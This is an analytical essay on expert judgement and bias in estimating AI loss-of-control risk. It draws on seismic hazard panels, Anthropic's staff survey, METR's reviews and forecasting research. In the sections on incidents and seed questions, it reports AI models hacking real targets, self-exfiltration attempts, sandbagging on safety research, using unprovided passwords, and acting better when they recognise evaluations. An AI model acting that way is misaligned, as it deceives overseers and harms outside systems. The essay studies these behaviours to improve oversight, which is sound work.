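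The committee generally preferred equal weights but allowed exceptions. Cooke and Goossens quote its advice that, on a panel of five with one outlier, the outlier's view might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if the aim is to represent the whole scientific community. Suppose four experts say 0.1% and the outlier says 10%. The average is about 2.1% with equal weights, and giving the outlier a weight of 1/100 lowers it to about 0.2%.

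A good argument for the lower weight is that if only one seismologist in a hundred holds a view, and that seismologist happens to be on a panel of five, equal weights make the view look twenty times as common as it is. Cooke and Goossens reply that lowering the weight for this reason produces a census of opinion, which can accurately report what scientists believe even when the scientists are wrong about earthquakes. They would rather ask whether the outlier did better or worse than the others on relevant questions with known answers.

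Cooke usually replies to people who doubt that seed questions are relevant by describing two experts, one who did very well on them and another who was massively overconfident, and asking whether the sceptic would really give both the same influence. In *Performance-based expert judgement*, Aspinall (2005) made a similar case to engineers working on earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. He proposed the Classical Model as an open way to decide how much influence an "Expert 5" should have.

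Cooke's question is persuasive for extreme cases, but less so when two experts' scores are close or the seed questions are only loosely related to the problem. Cooke and Goossens themselves say that if analysts can't find relevant seed questions, rational consensus isn't feasible and they should fall back on a census or a political consensus. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether good seed questions exist. For shaking at a nuclear site, they probably exist for some parts of the problem, such as how strongly a moderate earthquake will shake a recording station, but not for the largest earthquake a little-known fault can produce.

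The two approaches could also be combined. A SSHAC team could answer seed questions as a group at the end of its study, without anyone having to weight its members individually. The peer reviewers would then learn whether the team's ranges were too narrow. At present, they can confirm that the team considered the right models and gave reasons for its weights, but a team could do both and still be overconfident.

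Regulators have accepted the SSHAC procedure. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants in the western United States to use a Level 3 study when they reassessed their earthquake hazards. The procedure's estimates have been tested much less against actual earthquakes. If 60 sites ran for 30 years, and each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of shaking above some level, we would expect only 0.18 such events. The chance of seeing none would be 84%, and it would still be 58% if the true risk were three times as high.

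Estimates of weaker shaking are easier to check. Shaking above the level expected once a century at each site should occur about 18 times in the same 1,800 site-years, so a threefold error would be obvious, even though one earthquake can shake several sites. A study's estimates of rarer shaking would deserve little trust if it failed this test and somewhat more if it passed. Even a study that passed could be wrong about the strongest earthquakes, because they may depend on faults and ground conditions that had little effect on the weaker ones.

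## Biases in informants, staff surveys and evaluators

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic needed evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 at first chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

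Anthropic messaged the five directly to clarify what they had meant. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or that they thought less of the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in the original version of its May 2026 review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

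METR dropped that objection from an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. It kept most of its other criticisms, including that the lowest option, "under 50%", was far too broad. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance. Answers that broad can't support the verdict of "very low" that Anthropic wanted to justify, or its summary's description of the model as "far from being able to fully automate" such work.

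The form also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line described the survey as a main input for ruling that tier out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do.

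METR classed the selective follow-up as minor. It saw only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even gentle, honest questions distort a tally if only people on one side are asked them. If a fifth of the other eleven respondents had misread the survey question in the opposite direction, about two of them would have raised their answers if asked, but Anthropic would not have found out.

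METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own earlier experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. This is a good reason to distrust such surveys, but the programmers *overestimated* AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the model was further from replacing a researcher than they thought.

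METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

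METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage, surveying more staff, using neutral wording, and recording how much access each person had had to the model. These changes are sensible, but to fix the follow-up, Anthropic would also need to question everyone, or a random sample, in the same way. Giving the same leading form to 160 people would produce a more precise answer with the same bias.

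### Overconfidence

Someone is overconfident if they are more certain than their accuracy justifies. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In other groups of students, feedback cut the share of misses from 34% to 19%, which is still nearly ten times the expected 2%.

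Experts are overconfident in their own fields too. For *A Study of Expert Overconfidence* (2008), Shi-Woei Lin and Vicki Bier analysed roughly 5,000 ranges that experts had given with 90% confidence, drawn from the panels that Cooke and colleagues had collected. The amount of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts, and between questions within a study. The variation between experts is a reason to test them, but because overconfidence also varies between questions, a panel could do well on its seed questions and still be badly overconfident about a harder one, such as how often a misaligned model would evade a monitor.

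Some evidence supports the four-step question used in the IDEA protocol. Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Fiona Fidler and colleagues tested it on epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). The experts' ranges, once adjusted to 80% confidence, contained the truth 68% of the time. The researchers considered this much better than earlier studies had achieved, and the procedure also seemed to beat one that fixed the confidence level in advance. It is simple enough to use in any staff survey, but the ranges will probably still be somewhat too narrow.

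### Anchoring and availability

Professional experience doesn't protect people from anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number they have already seen. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to total 3 or 9. People who rolled a 3 chose an average sentence of 5.3 months, and people who rolled a 9 chose an average of 7.8 months, even though they had seen the number come from dice.

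Thinking of reasons why an anchor might be wrong reduces its effect. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by more than half when the experts first had to give reasons against the price. This could help evaluators who review the same company repeatedly, because they can't forget its previous rating.

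Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman read lists of men's and women's names to people. Each list had slightly fewer names of one sex, but those names were more famous. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list.

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect among 36 hospital doctors in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*. The doctors first reviewed some cases, then diagnosed new ones, some of which looked like the earlier cases but had different causes. Doctors in their second year of training scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the others. First-year doctors didn't show the bias, so a little experience may have made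 it worse by giving doctors more cases to be reminded of. The doctors' accuracy improved when they went back over each case and listed the findings for and against their diagnosis.

After the hacking incidents of 2026, evaluators could easily overrate the danger of models breaking into outside systems relative to quieter sabotage, such as a model putting less effort into safety research. The incidents should raise estimates of the risk from hacking. But they are much weaker evidence that hacking is a more likely route to catastrophe than the others, because a company that is attacked can complain, which makes hacking more likely to come to light than half-hearted research.

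### Confirmation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. For *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints. A colleague told them the pair came from a case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a man to the Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said the prints didn't match, and a fourth said there wasn't enough information to decide.

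Five people is a tiny sample, but each served as their own comparison. Evaluators are in a similar position when they read a company's explanation of a transcript before the transcript itself. In July 2026, anyone who had read that Claude thought its targets were simulated would naturally have noticed the lines in which Claude mentioned a simulation. A team could have one member write down an interpretation of the transcript before seeing the company's. Somebody still has to combine the transcript with everything else the team knows, but that person can then check whether the interpretation changed after the team saw the explanation.

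Asking people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed research about whether it deters murder. Both sides gave higher ratings to the studies that agreed with them, even after the researchers had told them to be as objective as possible. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

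It would have been useful to ask whether Anthropic would have messaged five people in the staff survey to check that they had understood the threshold if their answers had been unexpectedly *low*.

### Group pressure

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, in which he asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. They made mistakes less than 1% of the time when alone, but about 37% of the time after everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of that level.

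An employee who answers a survey about their own company's model is under more pressure than Asch's participants, who were among strangers and had nothing to lose. The question is also much harder than comparing lines, so a dissenter has more reason to suspect that colleagues know better. Delphi and IDEA both require private first answers, which remove the immediate pressure. Answers to Anthropic's survey seem to have been private at first, but an employee who gets a direct message about an unusual answer learns that someone has read it and found it odd.

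Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) reviewed 65 studies in which a group could find the best answer only by combining facts that different members held. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Teams evaluating loss-of-control risk can easily overlook evidence that only one member knows, and this is a serious problem because one member may have read the transcripts while another interviewed staff and a third tested the safeguards. The member who knows that a monitor was off for a week may mention it once and never return to it. Everyone should therefore see all the evidence in writing before the discussion starts. Disagreement also seems to help. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006),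 by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, found that groups more often solved problems that required pooling their information when members began with different preferences than when they began in agreement. A team leader who hears the same verdict from everyone at the start should probably slow the discussion down.

### When the judge has an interest in the answer

In motivated judgement, a person's conclusion drifts towards the one that suits them, often without their noticing. Unlike the biases above, it requires a stake in the answer. The 16 staff may have had one, since a finding that Opus 4.6 met the threshold could have meant stricter safeguards and delays to their own work. Evaluators who depend on the company may have one too.

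Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gave 139 professional auditors ambiguous accounts to judge. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. The auditors had no money at stake and no real client to disappoint, so the effect of a real contract could well be larger.

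*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there hired their own auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors usually reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

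This is unusually good evidence, although it doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. It supports Anthropic's view, as reported by Stanciuc, that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. The repeated measurements are harder to copy, because a second inspector can measure a chimney again but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. A second inspector could still check the facts that an AI evaluator reports, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day.

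Disclosing a conflict of interest protects people less than they might expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers more if other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. The advisers suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. People who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

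### Vetoes and redactions

When METR wrote its May review, Anthropic could redact confidential material or veto publication, but did neither. An unused veto can still influence a review, because an evaluator who fears one may soften a sentence before the company sees it. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wanted future agreements to cover only redactions, and it got this for the assessment it published in November.

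A right to redact is much better than a veto, because METR can still publish its conclusion, whatever it is. But because of the redactions in November, outsiders couldn't check whether that conclusion followed from the evidence. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company said it broadly agreed with METR's findings. An evaluator and a company can agree because they both read the evidence correctly or because they share blind spots, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which.

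### Can METR check Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges was responding to a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies give evaluators such as METR the kind of access bank supervisors have.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules.

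The financial ties are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also reports that METR split off from an organisation that had received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has mostly cut this tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

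Gyges's other objections would apply even if METR had no such ties. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal powers, and Anthropic can withdraw its access, whereas a bank cannot deny access to its supervisor.

METR's defenders can point out that it has said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that its own confidence rested mainly on the models' limits and not on the company's safeguards, and that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they had not. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published the last of these. But in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, METR has criticised the arguments and accepted the overall ratings. An independent evaluator would have done the same if the risk really was low, but so might one that was willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning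 and reluctant to challenge its conclusion. The difference would show in whether METR challenged a rating it thought was wrong.

The free tokens seem to be the weakest part of Gyges's case. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free tokens in its November assessment mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, and an evaluator can hardly use them for anything else. Staff numbers matter less for judging a risk than for supervising a company, because a few people can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample. But a few people can't watch everything, so Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading.

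Anthropic wants evaluators to be both expert in frontier models and independent, by which it means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. But people who understand these models well have often worked at an AI company or know many people who work at one. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators who were independent but easy to mislead.

Medical bodies manage a similar shortage without excluding everyone who has ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a rule at two American heart associations that lets panel members with a relevant tie to a drug company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to let someone with a relevant tie explain the evidence but not contribute a probability.

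Bak-Coleman compares this with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors *at the same time*. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's November assessment, and METR could still truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR did disclose the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knows about them. Given what Cain and colleagues found, it would have been better if the evaluator had also stepped back from the verdict.

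Asking several evaluators helps only if they are independent of one another. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, many of the forum's members share funders and staff. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Similar verdicts from two such organisations are weaker evidence than similar verdicts from organisations that don't share funders or personal ties.

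### What has helped intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts also have to combine intercepted messages, informants' stories and public documents into a probability, and some do it well. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts distinguished very well between events that occurred and events that didn't, and their forecasts were very well calibrated. Their main error was underconfidence, since likely events happened more often than they had forecast and unlikely ones less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

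Mandel and Barnes could substantially improve Canadian analysts' forecasts by moving the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. Evaluators of AI risk shouldn't copy this adjustment. It worked because the analysts had a long record that showed which way they erred, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. If an evaluator who says 2% is overconfident, moving the figure towards zero would make it worse. Evaluators should instead start building a record of their own, which the Canadian unit could do because its analysts attached numbers to their forecasts.

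Brief training has also helped forecasters. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, 2016) reports on a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, in which some volunteers received less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of four years. That is a modest gain for very little effort, though the questions usually resolved within a year.

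The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the best-known technique designed for intelligence analysts, has done less well. Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, developed it to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

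Heuer's table can give the wrong answer if the analyst simply counts the evidence against each hypothesis. Suppose a model has attacked a real system, and the analyst is deciding whether the cause was misalignment or a misunderstanding. One finding is 50 times as likely if the model is misaligned, and two others are each 1.5 times as likely if it misunderstood. The count favours misunderstanding, with one finding against it and two against misalignment. But multiplying the likelihood ratios favours misalignment by 50 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 22 to 1. Heuer did tell analysts to consider how well each piece of evidence separates the hypotheses, but the table makes this easy to forget.

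Tests of the technique have had mixed or poor results. Paul Lehner, Leonard Adelman and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked analysts to judge which of four tribes a person belonged to, a problem with a calculable answer. Analysts who had just learned the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained colleagues. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019) that trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The technique might work better if people followed it fully, but analysts with real deadlines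 will presumably skip steps too.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. Many of the analysts in the tribes experiment gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami corrected each person's answers so that they did, then averaged across people, and the two steps together cut the average error by 61%. Evaluators can do this with almost any set of estimates. For example, if someone gives a 60% chance that an incident was due to misalignment and a 70% chance that it was not, the evaluator can ask them to reconsider, or at least rescale the figures to 46% and 54%, before pooling them with other people's.

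## Applying tested weights to loss-of-control risk

After correcting a panel's estimates, an evaluator still has to decide how much each expert should count. Weighting experts by tested accuracy makes sense for loss of control only if four premises hold:

1. Someone can express the risk as definite quantities that experts are able to estimate.
2. Seed questions exist that resemble those quantities.
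3. Experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones.
4. There are enough independent experts, and a short test can measure how much they differ in skill.

If any of these is false, tested weights could do worse than equal ones, because they would shift influence between experts for no good reason.

### Expressing the risk as quantities

Parts of the risk fit this form well. For example, an evaluator can ask how likely a model is to try to copy itself to outside computers in the next six months, and what share of such attempts a monitor would miss.

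Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method for modelling AI risk works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can't take them back, looks like such a risk. It involves no attempts that could be counted and no moment when a monitor fails, so the premise is probably false for it at present.

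Estimates for the more sudden kind also tend to be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios that someone chose to model. Better weights can improve the estimate for the scenarios a model includes but can't add the missing ones.

Even specialists can get the wording of a question wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, corrected its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed a problem with a survey question that asked people to predict the panel's own later judgement. The institute had misreported what the answers meant.

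### Possible seed questions

Analysts can take some seed questions from evaluations with unpublished results. For example, before the British AI Security Institute's hacking exercise became public, an analyst could have asked experts in how many of the 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real targets. The answer was 9. Such questions are fairly closely related to loss-of-control risk, since they concern how often a current model misbehaves when it has the chance. Analysts would have to exclude anyone who might have seen the results, which could rule out many of the best-informed people.

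The larger problem is that the model may recognise the evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real sessions but in only 1% of tests, because it recognises most tests and behaves better in them. An expert who thinks the true rate is 1% will do better on the seed question than one who thinks it is 5%. The analyst will then give more weight to the expert who is wrong about real use, which is worse than not testing the experts at all.

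Asking experts to predict the counts from a transcript search before it is run avoids much of this problem, because most of the transcripts come from real use. The analyst would write down the search method, collect the experts' estimates and then run the search. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could have provided several questions, such as how many the first scan would flag (9.2 million), though that question is mostly about the scan. The question closest to the target was how many further serious incidents would turn up, but the answer was zero, which the Classical Model handles badly. Questions about milder and more common events, such as a model using a password that nobody gave it, would work better. These questions come close to the target for careless misbehaviour but not for concealed sabotage, because a search counts only what it can detect.

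Questions about the next model's benchmark scores are the easiest to write but the furthest from loss-of-control risk, since the scores measure only what a model can do. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish a model's time horizon long after release, or skip the model, so a seed question could go unanswered. Experts also have to extrapolate, since a new flagship model often outscores every earlier one. When Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of language models to predict scores on one hacking benchmark, the panels made their largest errors on systems that had outscored every system they had seen.

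Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. If a new model is much better than expected, an expert may underestimate it on ten benchmarks at once, and the calibration score will count this as ten separate mistakes. If all ten results depended entirely on that one surprise, a perfectly calibrated expert would see all ten land above their 95% quantiles one time in twenty. The Classical Model would treat that as practically impossible and give the expert almost no weight. Analysts should therefore use only one or two benchmark questions about each AI model.

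The closest match to judging loss-of-control risk is estimating a monitor's catch rate on held-out cases. The company plants imitation sabotage attempts and withholds some of the results. The experts read how the monitor works, see the other results and estimate what share of the held-out attempts it caught. A monitor's miss rate is one of the factors in the real risk calculation, so an expert who estimates it well has shown a directly relevant skill. The results can also be surprising enough to show which experts judge better. For example, few people would have guessed that one of Anthropic's monitors would do far worse when it read a model's reasoning.

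However, people or weaker models usually write the imitation attempts, whereas a capable misaligned model would look for attempts that the monitor misses. An analyst could narrow this gap by testing the monitor on a type of sabotage that nobody used in building it.

An evaluator could probably write 15 reasonable seed questions from these sources, mostly about catch rates and unpublished evaluations. None of the questions would test whether an expert can judge what happens after a model escapes.

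### How well people have predicted AI progress

The best-known test of AI forecasts began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, and "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The debates did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

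By 2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
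| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four outcomes and multiply the ratios, the result favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are far from independent. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

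However, across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology, the institute found that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

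Later forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which then stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. About five sixths of the rise that experts expected in eight months had already happened.

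In a wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. This is one writer's scoring, and it included Todd's own forecasts, but it agrees with the tournament. A panel's forecasts of capability are therefore likely to be too low, and an evaluator can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares by changing the weights.

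### Whether accuracy carries over to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on catastrophic risk, and none was statistically significant.

In a large panel like this one, giving more weight to accurate forecasters would therefore have left the pooled estimate of catastrophe roughly unchanged. Accuracy could still matter, because the correlation would also be zero if accurate forecasters judged catastrophe better but the others erred equally in both directions. If most of the less accurate forecasters had erred in the same direction, though, the accurate ones should have given different estimates, and they didn't, so the finding is weak evidence against the premise that accuracy carries over to judgements of catastrophe.

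The weights depend heavily on the choice of seed questions. If an analyst had used all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters would have received similar weights. Using only the four AI questions would have given more weight to the experts, and so to their higher estimates of extinction risk. The AI questions test whether people can predict how fast AI improves, but much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about something else, so their closeness to the subject is a weaker reason to prefer them than it seems.

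In a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience of forecasting or researching AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The medians were 20% and 8% respectively. When they assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so that one piece of evidence would have nearly ended their disagreement.

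The same people estimated the chance of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, a gap of at least 36 times. The gap remained even on the assumption that progress became three or ten times as fast, because the superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such upheaval. With only 18 people, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is important because seed questions about capability only test people on the point where new evidence would bring them together, which leaves their lasting disagreement untested.

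Forecasts from the larger panel also suggest that the risk depends only partly on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Knowing the exact speed of progress could therefore resolve a fivefold difference, which is large but much smaller than the gap in the pilot study.

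That survey also asked about a less extreme event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. The two groups gave similar estimates for this event, though they disagreed about more extreme harm. Events of this size may eventually provide better seed questions than benchmark scores do.

Evidence from other fields supports expecting accuracy on tested questions to carry over to similar ones. Cooke's cross-validations found that performance weights helped on new questions, but these came from the same set as the questions used to calculate the weights. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that about a million resolved forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential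 areas. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander says researchers still have to learn how forecasting skill declines on less conventional questions.

Lorenz and Fritz suggest a more modest use of such tests. They treat accuracy on checkable questions as a necessary condition, so an estimator that fails is unreliable, but one that passes may still be unreliable too. For loss-of-control risk, this supports using seed questions to remove people who do very badly, but it gives little reason to weight one person who passed three times as heavily as another.

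### Finding enough independent experts

A panel on loss of control may be even harder to recruit than the panel for SaferAI's cyberattack study, because many people who understand both the models and their safeguards work for the companies being evaluated.

The available experts may not be very independent of one another either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when various forecasters expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. During 2025, only one of them moved their date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Sensible people should respond similarly to the same news, but they can also misread it in the same way. Eight such forecasters might give an evaluator little more information than two or three.

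Experts also may not differ enough in skill to justify different weights. In the tournament, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between experts' and superforecasters' predictions and no systematic differences between professions. Individuals within a group may differ more, as they did on Cooke's panels, but an evaluator would have to test them to find out, because job titles are a poor guide to skill.

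AI forecasting systems could be added to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that these systems now rank with the best human forecasters on that test. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Analysts can score such systems on thousands of questions, so luck would affect the systems' scores much less than it affects the score of an expert who answers only ten.

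Wilson's results also favour some selection by skill. A team of all 274 systems did far worse than the top ten and finished 12 points per question behind the professionals. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection if the ten were chosen using the same questions. However, many systems rely on the same few underlying models, so including more of them adds little independent judgement. It also remains awkward to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are.

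### How a model differs from a volcano

Montserrat's panels had the great advantage of forecasting the same volcano for 17 years, so what they learned from one forecast still applied to the next. In six months, the usual gap between the committee's meetings, Anthropic's risk assessments moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5. An expert who earned a high score by judging the first model well may not judge the second as well, and the evaluator may not have time to find out before a third arrives.

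Jackson and colleagues' participants generally agreed that analysts should update risk models when the evidence changes, not only at fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would each justify an update. Evaluators should update experts' weights in the same way. They could keep experts' scores on questions about older AI models but add a few seed questions about each new one, so that the scores on obsolete systems gradually count for less.

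Volcanologists can compare many volcanoes, and they know of many periods of earthquakes that were followed by eruptions and many that weren't. Earlier AI models are a partial substitute for those other volcanoes. They show how often models cheat on tasks or misuse access, and whether monitors notice. But none of them has caused people to permanently lose control, so they can't show how often small incidents lead to large ones.

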